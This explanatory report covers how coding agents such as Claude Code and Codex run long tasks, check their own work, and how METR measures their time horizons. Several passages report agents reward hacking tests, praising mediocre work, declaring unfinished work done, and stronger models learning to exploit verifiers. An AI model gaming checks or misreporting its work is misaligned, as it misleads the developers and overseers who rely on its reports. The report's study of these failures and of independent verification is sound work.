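# Coding agents on long tasks: how far they get, how well they check their own work, and how they fail in production

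## How a coding agent works and what checking its own work means

A coding agent is an AI model that works on software by reading files, editing them and running commands in a loop until it decides it is done. A chatbot can write code, but a person has to paste the code into a project, run it and find out whether it works. A coding agent does those steps itself. Two widely used agents are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Both came out in the first half of 2025.

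Developers now give agents long-horizon tasks, which need many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours, days or longer. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex an empty project and a specification for a graphic design tool. The agent ran for about 25 hours without interruption and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. Choi, who works at OpenAI, calls this an experiment and says the result is neither perfect nor ready for production. Hardly anyone will read 30,000 lines as they are written, so most of the checking on a task this size falls to the agent or to whatever the developer has set up around it.

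### One run, from request to pull request

If a developer tells Claude Code to "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Each action is an exchange between the model, which only produces text, and the harness. The harness is the program around the model that supplies its tools and instructions, manages its memory and determines when a run ends.

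*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this exchange in Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt containing descriptions of the tools (one runs shell commands, another updates a plan), the folders the model may write to, the cases in which it must ask permission, the project's standing instructions and, last, the developer's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular command. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. A single request from the developer can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

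The same model may do better in one harness than in another, because the harness controls what the model sees and can do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, cites SWE-agent, an early academic harness with its own commands for browsing, editing and testing code. SWE-agent's design affected results even when the model stayed the same. Zhu and Cai therefore attribute a benchmark score to the whole configured system, not just the model.

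The developer also picks an effort level, which controls how much the model thinks and how many tokens (the word fragments models read and write) it uses on a request. Claude Opus 5 has five levels, from low to max, and defaults to high, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Choi's run used "Extra High". Published comparisons sometimes mix levels. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, compares that model's extra-high-effort score on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 with a medium-effort score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

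Building a design tool needs a written plan much more than fixing a few failing tests does, and Choi kept the plan in four files. One held the specification and a list of checks the work had to pass to count as done. A second split the work into milestones, each with commands to validate it and a rule that the agent must repair any failure before moving on. The other two contained instructions for how the agent should work and a record of its progress and decisions.

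Files matter because the model's working memory is limited. Each round makes the prompt longer, and the context window limits how many tokens, input and output combined, the model can handle in one call. When a session nears that limit, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, a process called compaction. Claude Code's summary keeps the developer's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. A rule such as "leave the payment module alone", given once in the first hour, could be gone by the fifth with nothing on the screen to show it. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a project file that Claude Code loads in every session. The agent could similarly reread Choi's files no matter how much of the conversation had been lost.

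A context reset is a more drastic alternative to compaction, in which a fresh agent starts with an empty context window and a handover note. An engineer at Anthropic needed resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, because it tended to wrap up its work early as its context filled, and compaction alone did not stop this. Opus 4.5, released two months later, largely did not have this problem, so the engineer removed the resets.

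An agent can also save room by handing part of the task to a subagent, a second agent that it starts and briefs. A Claude Code subagent normally starts with its own empty context window and returns a summary when it finishes, so the main agent does not receive the commands and outputs behind that summary. In Anthropic's own testing, Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds of subagents and sometimes more than a thousand.

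The agent then edits the code and, ideally, runs a command after each edit to see what the edit did. The command's output gives the agent evidence from outside the model. Without it, the agent has only its own reading of the code. A failed test or a compiler error goes into the prompt, and the next edit responds to it. In Choi's run, the agent hit failures of this kind after milestones and repaired them before continuing.

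The loop stops when the model sends a message that contains no tool call. Codex treats any such message as the end of the turn, whether the model is reporting a finished job or asking the developer a question. This basic loop doesn't test whether the report is true, but a developer can add a stricter stopping rule. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a Claude Code command, /goal, which sets a condition for stopping, such as a score of at least 90 from Lighthouse, a tool that grades web pages. Each time the agent tries to stop, a separate evaluator model checks whether the condition is met. If it isn't, the evaluator sends the agent back to work, unless the agent has used up its allotted tries.

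In a team, the finished work usually becomes a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that goes through review before joining the shared codebase. The team's server typically runs its own tests on the changes, and a colleague may read them. If someone else has edited the same lines, the version-control system may be unable to combine the two sets of changes, which is called a merge conflict. The agent can resume work at this stage. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Code checks an open pull request every five minutes, responds to review comments and fixes failing tests.

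### The kinds of check, and who does the checking

Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as a model that tests its own work as it goes. How much that is worth depends on the test.

Compiling is the check that takes the least effort. A compiler turns source code into a program and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Type checkers and linters catch some further mistakes, such as passing text to a function that takes a number, without running the program. Code that passes is well formed but may still do the wrong thing, such as apply last year's tax rate.

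A unit test checks behaviour by running a small piece of the program on chosen inputs and comparing the output with an expected answer, so it is only as reliable as that answer. An agent that has misread the request may write the same misreading into both the code and the test, and the test will then pass. For this reason, researchers who score agents often use both visible tests, which the agent can see and run while it works, and hidden tests, which they keep back to score the result. An agent that does well on the visible tests and badly on the hidden ones may have missed some cases, or it may have engaged in reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure.

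Some faults appear only when somebody uses the program. The engineer at Anthropic asked a single agent running Opus 4.5 to build a tool for making retro video games. The application opened and looked much as expected, and game characters appeared on the screen, but they did not respond to any input. The link between the characters' definitions and the running game was broken, with no visible sign of the break. To catch such faults, an agent has to run the program and use it. In Anthropic's sample instructions for changes to a web page, the agent opens the page in a browser, clicks the new control, confirms that the right thing happens, takes screenshots before and after, and looks for new errors in the browser's console. If any step fails, the agent must fix the problem and start again from the first step.

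If an older version of the program exists, the agent can check its work by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. This works well when behaviour should stay the same, such as when the agent rewrites the program in another language or tidies the code. It helps little with a new feature, because the old version has no output to compare against. Matching the old version's output also means keeping its bugs.

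The last kind of check is review by a second model, which reads the changes or tries out the program and reports faults. It can assess questions with no clear pass or fail, such as whether a page is confusing or whether the code does more than the developer asked for, but it tends to be too lenient. Early versions of the Anthropic engineer's reviewer found real problems and then approved the work anyway, and making it stricter took several rewrites of its instructions.

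These checks differ in who carries them out as well as in method. In self-verification, the agent that produced the work also checks it. In independent review, the work is checked by a separate model, a person or a test suite that the agent did not write. A unit test can be either, depending on whether the agent wrote it. Running the program in a browser is self-verification if the agent does it, however thorough the check.

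The distinction matters because, as the same engineer found, agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The engineer also found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the producing agent critical of itself. Zhu and Cai say that verification has to compare the observed state of the system with the goal, and that asking the same model whether it believes it succeeded does not do this. By this standard, self-verification can still be good evidence if it rests on something observable, like a test result or a screenshot.

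A fresh session of the same model is a more independent reviewer than the agent that did the work, but less independent than a different model or a person. Anthropic recommends a reviewer with fresh context because the main agent's reasoning does not influence it. The reviewer has still had the same training as the agent, so it may well miss the same things.

### Why checking matters more as tasks grow

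If each step of a 100-step run has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the result, the run has a 37% chance of success (0.99^100), because all 100 steps must go right. Checks that catch and repair 80% of these errors reduce the chance that a step leaves a fatal error to 0.2%, and the run then succeeds 82% of the time. If the checks catch and repair only 30%, the chance per step is 0.7% and the run succeeds 50% of the time.

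In general, if p is the chance of a fatal error at each step, c the share of errors that the checks catch and repair, and n the number of steps, then

probability of success = (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ

With p at 1%, the formula gives these results for shorter and longer runs:

| Steps in the run | No checks | Checks catch 30% | Checks catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% | 82% |
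| 500 | 0.7% | 3% | 37% |

The better checks raise the chance of success by 8 percentage points on a ten-step job, which a busy developer might not notice, and by 45 points on a 100-step job. Catching 80% of errors lets a run be about five times as long as one with no checks for the same chance of success, while catching 30% lets it be only about 1.4 times as long. Going from 80% to 90% would double the possible length, so the last few errors that a check misses matter a great deal on long tasks.

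The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that checks work equally well at every step, that repairs introduce no new errors, and that the agent has no other way to recover. Real runs break these assumptions in ways that can raise or lower the odds of success. Agents often stumble on an earlier mistake and fix it without a formal check, which raises the odds. Errors also cluster, because one misreading of the request can spoil twenty steps at once. Clustering by itself leaves more runs free of error than the formula predicts, but an agent's own tests are likely to share its misreading, so c may be close to zero for those errors. Some errors can't be repaired even after a check finds them. Claude Code, for example, can restore the files it has edited but cannot undo a change to a live database. The 1% is illustrative, not a measurement of any model.

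### The models and their release dates

Coding agents' habits of stopping early or skipping checks can change from one release to the next, as they did between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so a finding about an agent should be reported with the model and date. Anthropic's Claude models come in tiers. Haiku is the smallest, followed by Sonnet and then Opus, and in June 2026 Anthropic added Fable for the hardest technical work. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable without some of its safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as OpenAI's model for the hardest projects and Sol as the cheaper one for everyday work.

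| Model | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 16 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 28 May 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
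| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 24 July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 28 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | by 7 October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 | Google | by November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 |

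Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) give the date for Sonnet 5.5, and an earlier entry covers Opus 5. Axios published *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) on the day Fable 5 came out, and *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) on the day Fable 5.1 did. The date for Opus 5.5 is that of Anthropic's evaluation report, as given in CodeSOTA's guide to agent benchmarks, *Evaluate the whole agent* (2026). The guide already listed GPT-6.1 Sol on 7 October. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) places GPT-6 Astra in September, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the day for the GPT-6.2 pair.

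## Three views on how much to trust an agent working alone

Developers, researchers and the companies that sell coding agents agree that an agent's work needs some check, but they disagree about whose check should count and how much of a software job any check can cover. In the delegation view, an agent can run largely unattended if it has a clear goal and a way to test its output. In the independence view, the producer of code can't be its only judge, so trust has to rest on evidence the agent did not make. In the intent view, the tighter limits are what people wanted but never wrote down and how much work they can review, neither of which tests capture.

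### Delegation: a goal and a way to test it

Osmani (2026), who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, argues in *Agentic Verification* that an agent that can't test its output is guessing. Somebody then has to read the changes, run the program, find the bugs and report them back, which is slow and takes up that person's whole attention. With a test to run, the agent can make a change, read the result and try again before anyone looks. Osmani would choose a much better feedback loop over a slightly better model. A month later, in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) wrote that a developer who has to check everything can run one or two agents at a time, while one with good verification loops can run dozens or hundreds.

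Part of the argument is that agents make tests less expensive. Teams used to skimp on tests because people had to write them. Now an agent can write them, and they then run as ordinary software, which uses few extra tokens. A team can also turn each mistake into a permanent test or a rule in the project's instructions, so the checks improve with use.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, let it work with less supervision as 2026 went on. InfoQ (2026) reported that Cherny's main tip in January was to give Claude a way to verify its work, which could make the result two to three times better. At the time, Cherny switched off all permission prompts only for long tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage. By June Cherny had stopped prompting Claude directly and was writing loops that prompt it and decide what it does next, according to *大人，AI编程又变天了* (2026)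 on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). In September Anthropic released Projects, a feature that splits one conversation into parallel threads and keeps working after the user leaves. "I stopped managing sessions," Cherny wrote in a post included in Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026).

Cat Wu, also of the Claude Code team, has described the aim as "a world where humans don't need to be in the loop". The remark comes from a conference conversation that Willison (2026) transcribed in July as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. The team's approach, as Wu describes it, is more cautious than that aim suggests. At first, people reviewed everything. Once the automated reviewer was catching every issue in changes to certain files, the team stopped reviewing those files by hand. If a change later causes an incident, the team adds it to the reviewer's test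 cases. A named owner still reads every change to the most critical code.

Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar gave rewriting a working program from scratch as an example of a job that suits this approach. Programmers have long warned each other never to do this, but Shihipar now favours it if the test suite is good, because the old code is itself a specification and may be the only one anyone has.

OpenAI's guidance for Codex covers a narrower range of work. *Follow a goal* recommends the /goal command for tasks with a verifiable stopping condition, such as code migrations and large refactors, which restructure code without changing what it does. A sample goal in *Using Goals in Codex* is to bring p95 latency, the response time that 95% of requests stay within, below 120 milliseconds without breaking the correctness tests. Codex continues until it succeeds, uses up its budget, meets a blocker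 that needs the user, or is interrupted by the user. The goal's text is both the opening prompt and the definition of done, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*, and Codex itself uses it to judge whether the task is complete.

Choi described the direction as "less babysitting, more delegation with guardrails". People would steer at milestones and still make the design, architecture and product decisions. In *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* (2026), OpenAI likewise promises to teach users when to delegate and when human oversight is most valuable.

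Both companies sell what they recommend, and agents that run all night use a lot of tokens. Huxiu notes that a loop that runs every minute for eight hours makes 480 calls to the model. When someone objected that a $20 subscription could never cover this, Peter Steinberger of OpenAI, another advocate of loops, agreed and asked whether the person's time was worth nothing. Latent Space puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in July 2026 and mentions a planned stock-market listing. But Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code, so Anthropic would also suffer if the method failed.

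### Independence: the builder can't be the only judge

Software engineers worried about developers checking their own work long before language models existed. Standards for critical software require people other than the developers to verify it, with separate methods, management and funding. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), from the École de technologie supérieure in Montréal, applies the same principle to coding agents and proposes its own assurance framework.

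They begin with what correctness means. Let R be what the people who want the software need, S the written specification, W the assumptions about where the software will run, and P the program. A correct development satisfies

P ⊨ S and S ∧ W ⊨ R

In words, the program meets the specification, and meeting the specification guarantees that the need is met as long as the assumptions hold. An agent that validates its own work writes both the program and the tests from its own reading of the specification.

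One of their sample requirements is that retrying a payment must never create a second transaction. Suppose the agent assumes that a timeout means the payment failed, when sometimes the payment went through and only the reply was lost. The agent writes code that retries after a timeout, and a test in which the timed-out payment never went through. The test passes, but some customers are charged twice. Rerunning the test would not catch the error, because the code and the test contain the same mistake.

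Self-checking can also fail even when the agent has read the specification correctly. The agent tests only the behaviours it thought of, so the rest of the program may work, but there is no evidence that it does. If a later change breaks an untested behaviour, the whole suite still passes.

The last problem comes from using tests to decide when to stop. Far more programs pass a given set of visible tests than meet the full specification, and an agent that stops when the tests pass has no reason to prefer the correct ones. Sion and April define the resulting evaluation gap as

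evaluation gap = Pr(program passes visible tests) − Pr(program passes hidden tests)

where both sets of tests come from the same specification. A positive gap means that visible success overstates how correct the program is.

Their remedy is to divide the work among three parties. The builder writes the program. A verifier derives tests from the specification before it sees any code, and hides them from the builder. When a test fails, the builder receives an example it can reproduce, such as the sequence of requests that led to the double payment, but never the test itself. The verifier may not repair anything, because it would then become a second builder. A person decides whether to release the program, using a report that lists what passed and what nobody verified.

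That person also approves a "Verification Contract" before the builder writes any code. The contract states what the verifier must demonstrate, and its length depends on the number of requirements and risks, so a person could still read it when the program has grown too large to review. This is the framework's main appeal for a team that can't keep up with its agents.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) raises a similar worry about model training. The Qwen Team, part of the Chinese company Alibaba, builds coding models with the kinds of checks the paper describes, so it has a stake in both the problem and the solution. During training, a model gets a reward when its code satisfies a verifier, which may be a test suite, a scoring guide or another model. Every verifier is a proxy for what people want, and the gap between the two grows as the model gets stronger and learns to satisfy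 the verifier in ways nobody wanted.

The team wants a verifier to be usable at scale, faithful to what the user wants, and hard to fool. Most existing methods meet two of these criteria. Tests scale and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. A model acting as judge scales and can consider more of what the user wants, but a stronger model can learn to exploit it. Expert review is faithful and hard to fool, but there aren't enough experts. The team concludes that no fixed verifier stays good as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding them.

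This reasoning concerns training, when rewards change the model. Running a finished agent doesn't change the model, but the agent may still have habits it learned in training, and a loop that retries until the tests pass also selects for code that passes. The Qwen argument is also a problem for a simple version of the independence view, because a separately written test suite is a proxy too, and an agent could learn to exploit it. Sion and April try to prevent this by withholding the tests, and the Qwen Team by replacing the verifier when it stops being effective.

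### Intent: what the tests leave out

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, thinks the difficulty starts earlier, with the request. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (27 October 2026), it wrote that software engineering by agents "remains far from solved". In its experience, people have to step in because models struggle to infer what the user wants, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term consequences of a change.

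Cognition accepts that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications, and says that most coding benchmarks measure this skill. It quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 that asks for a faster version of a library for analysing networks. The prompt specifies which features to leave out, which version of the library to compare against, and the required 5,000-fold speed-up. Colleagues rarely write such detailed requests. They are more likely to say that the search page is slow, and expect whoever fixes it to reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and write tests that would catch a bug.

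A user might report that one function mishandles dates without mentioning that a neighbouring function has the same fault. A test written from the report will pass as soon as the agent fixes the first function. An independent verifier doesn't solve this problem, because it could easily write the same test from the same report. Someone has to notice that the user would want both functions fixed.

Cognition treats this as a skill that models do not yet have. Its ideal agent would take an informal request, work out the constraints and preferences behind it, allow for the user's blind spots and finish without repeated corrections. Cognition has an interest in playing down this weakness, because it sells this kind of product, but also in emphasizing it, because its statement introduces a benchmark the company built to measure it.

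Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They were writing on 10 November about AI systems that do AI research, so applying the remark to everyday software is an inference. An earlier essay on their site, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gives the reasoning. Success in research often isn't clear at the time, and a researcher must judge which ideas to pursue and when to abandon one. Some software work is similar, such as choosing an architecture that must last ten years, but translating a program into another language mostly isn't, because the new version can be compared with the old one.

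Kapoor and colleagues also expect the speed of human and organisational change, more than AI capability, to set the pace at which society transforms. They were announcing a non-profit research organisation devoted to such bottlenecks, and the earlier essay acknowledges that its authors are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI. The essay appeals to Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, then

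overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If writing code takes half the time a team needs to deliver a feature, and agents do it 100 times faster, the team delivers just under twice as fast, because deciding what to build and reviewing it take as long as before.

Review may even take longer, since there is more to read. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) report in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that daily changes to the main repository Anthropic's teams share rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. They say that line-by-line human review at that rate is incredibly difficult, if not impossible. They also point out that review spreads an understanding of the code through the team, as well as finding faults. Automated checks can find many of the faults, but a passing test doesn't teach anyone how the system works. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental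 Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team as saying that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. Without one, a team may find it harder to judge the long-term consequences that Cognition worries about.

### Where the views overlap

The leading advocates of delegation don't trust an agent's report on its own work. Osmani warns that a unit test may reflect the agent's misunderstanding, recommends tests that go through the whole feature as a user would, and says a human is still responsible for what ships. Huxiu reports that Anthropic engineers have called self-evaluation a trap. On the Claude Code team, a second agent reviews each change in a fresh context, and a classifier then sets the number of people who must approve it at zero, one or two. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

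Anthropic recommends a reviewer with fresh context, which can be a subagent. Sion and April would welcome the fresh context, but their definition of independence also requires that the builder's control loop not start, configure or stop the verifier. A subagent that the builder launches therefore does not meet their definition.

Sion and April partly agree with the intent view. They concede that verification can't close the gap between what people need and what is specified, since a verifier working from a wrong specification will approve the wrong program. Their contract therefore records open questions for a person to answer, such as whether an administrator of a service that stores private documents may read all of them. This works only for doubts that the verifier detects, so a convention that everyone on the team takes for granted may never be listed.

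In an online discussion of *The Verification Horizon*, a commenter who appears to be one of its authors suggests that agents can help people specify what they want, because each time a stronger model exploits a verifier, it exposes something people wanted but had never managed to put into words.

*'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) describes a technique that draws on all three views. It suits judgements that no program can settle, such as whether a set of tests is enough to show that the software meets a requirement. The agent makes the judgement and writes an evidence file with its reasoning and the inputs it used. Automated checks confirm that the file exists and that the inputs are accurate, and if an input changes, the agent has to reconsider. Nothing proves the reasoning right, but people and other agents can read it later, look for mistakes and challenge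 it.

### The questions on which they part

The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts. The table sets out what each view needs to be true.

| Question | Would favour delegation | Would favour independence | Would favour intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large a task do agents finish? | They finish work worth days or weeks from a short brief | They finish long tasks by their own tests and fail hidden ones | They finish long tasks with full specifications and fail shorter, vaguer ones |
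| Do their own checks catch their errors? | They catch nearly everything a separate reviewer would | A separate reviewer finds many errors they missed | The errors that survive both kinds of check come mainly from unstated requirements |
| Can tests serve as a target? | Scores on visible and hidden tests stay close as models improve | The scores drift apart, and outside checks expose the gap | Code passes the hidden tests too, and the project's maintainers still reject it |
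| When should an agent stop or delegate? | It stops only at real blockers, and its subagents save time | It declares unfinished work done until an outside check sends it back | It carries on where a question to the user would have changed the result |
| Do teams gain? | They deliver more with less human review and no more faults | They gain only where independent checks are in place | They produce more code but deliver little faster, because people are the bottleneck |

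A 25-hour run from a detailed specification is some evidence that an agent can keep working for a long time, but little evidence that it can work out what the user wants, because a person had already done much of the interpreting. Reports of results on long tasks need to include how much the agent was told.

For self-checking, it also matters how independent the checker must be from the builder. If a fresh session of the same model catches most of what the builder missed, the Claude Code team would need to add little to what it already does to follow the independence view. A team that buys everything from one supplier has a problem if the checker must be a person or another company's model. Sion and April's study tries both a verifier in a fresh context and a verifier from another provider.

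One bad result wouldn't settle whether tests can serve as a target, because a supporter of delegation can answer that the tests were poor and better ones will fix the problem. The Qwen Team makes a stronger claim, since it expects each fix to stop working as models improve. Judging that claim requires results from several generations of models.

The rules for stopping have a weakness that follows from the intent view. Codex pauses at a blocker that needs the user, but an agent won't recognize an unstated constraint as a blocker, so it continues. Stopping more often would catch some of these cases, but it would require more of the supervision that delegation is meant to save. Delegating to subagents adds another risk, because each one works from a brief that may leave out a constraint available to the main agent.

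Osmani, Lunt and Wang offer a measure for teams that all three camps could largely accept. They count human approvals and comments, measure how long a change waits for a person, and track how often the team has to undo a change or deal with an incident. If undone changes and incidents rise, they say, the team has only moved the human time from reviewing to repairing. The measure works best for faults that appear quickly, but code that duplicates an existing function or ignores the project's design can go a year before it causes problems.

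## How large a task agents can finish

Lines of code are a poor measure of how hard a software task is, because a ten-line fix can take longer than a thousand lines of routine code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In November 2026 the best agents had a 50% time horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks, but they do much worse on the everyday work of the companies that build them.

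### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task completed once in two hours and once in eight counts as a four-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took. METR then runs the agent six times on each task, within limits on tokens and time. An automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking.

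The next step is to fit a logistic curve to the agent's results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, α is higher for more capable agents, and β sets how quickly the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The logarithm on the left is a natural logarithm. At the 50% horizon, p / (1 − p) equals 1 and the left side is zero.

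Take an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a β of 0.6. For 80% success, p / (1 − p) is 4, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The task must therefore be 1.39 / 0.6, or 2.3, doublings shorter than 40 hours, which makes the 80% horizon about 8 hours. The same curve gives these chances at other lengths:

| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 96% |
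| 8 hours | 80% |
| 20 hours | 65% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 80 hours | 35% |
| 160 hours | 23% |

With a β of 1.2, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 18 hours, even though the 50% horizon would still be 40 hours. A developer who plans to leave an agent unsupervised probably cares more about the 80% figure, or a higher one. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

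METR's original method estimates a separate slope, β, for each agent. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found that curves with a single β shared by all agents were better at predicting results kept out of the fit on 11 of 12 measures. If all agents do share the same slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two grow at the same rate.

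A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5, OpenAI's model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped with only about a third of these tasks.

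The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent works on it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon may finish a 40-hour task in an afternoon. Similarly, Choi's 25-hour run with GPT-5.3-Codex does not show that the model had a 25-hour horizon. EdgeBench, a benchmark with runs of 12 hours or more, tests whether an agent can make use of a long run. It does not measure how long the same work would take a person.

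Completing many small jobs doesn't lengthen an agent's time horizon either. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could work on them at once. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

METR bases its task lengths on the time taken by skilled contractors who have never seen the project before, and it keeps the tasks self-contained to be fair to both the contractors and the agents. It therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who has worked on the code for years might need much less time, so a 40-hour horizon represents less than 40 hours of an experienced employee's work.

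### METR's update of November 2026

By the spring of 2026, the strongest models failed too few of METR's tasks to show clearly at what task length their success falls off. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to the news site The Information, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. On 20 November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's new task suite includes tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the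 old ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. If the slope of 0.6 in the example also held for real agents, the 80% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by 2.3 doublings, or about eight months. In that case, if the trend continues, the best agent next summer would have an 80% chance of completing a job that today's best agent has a 50% chance of completing.

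Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement and give no quick feedback. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes the contrast to training. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm.

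Neither of these tasks is software engineering, but choosing a software architecture calls for similar judgement. METR's staff may also be unusually demanding when judging designs for their own field. Kapoor, who has argued that AI is far better at verifiable than open-ended work, welcomed METR's more creative tasks and was not surprised by the result.

### How far to trust the number

Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and repeated the calculation. The doubling times in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* depend on both the tasks and the starting year:

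| Trend measured since | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun the oldest models on the larger suite, so the two figures in the first row share some data. The 3.6 months in the November coverage is about 110 days, between the two more recent trends on the 228 tasks, so it is not evidence that progress sped up during 2026.

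Changing the tasks also changed the estimated horizons of individual models. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 minutes to 320 (5 hours 20 minutes), with a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. The harness may also matter. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes in METR's old harness and 164 in the new one, although the intervals are wide and overlap (56 to 247 minutes in the old harness and 71 to 437 in the new one).

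The human times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. METR used an expert's estimate instead of a measured time for 29% of the 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian. It had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, probably because timing a 40-hour task requires several skilled people to spend a week each on it, and some of them will fail.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. METR averages the times of successful human attempts only. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. Assuming a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people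 shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

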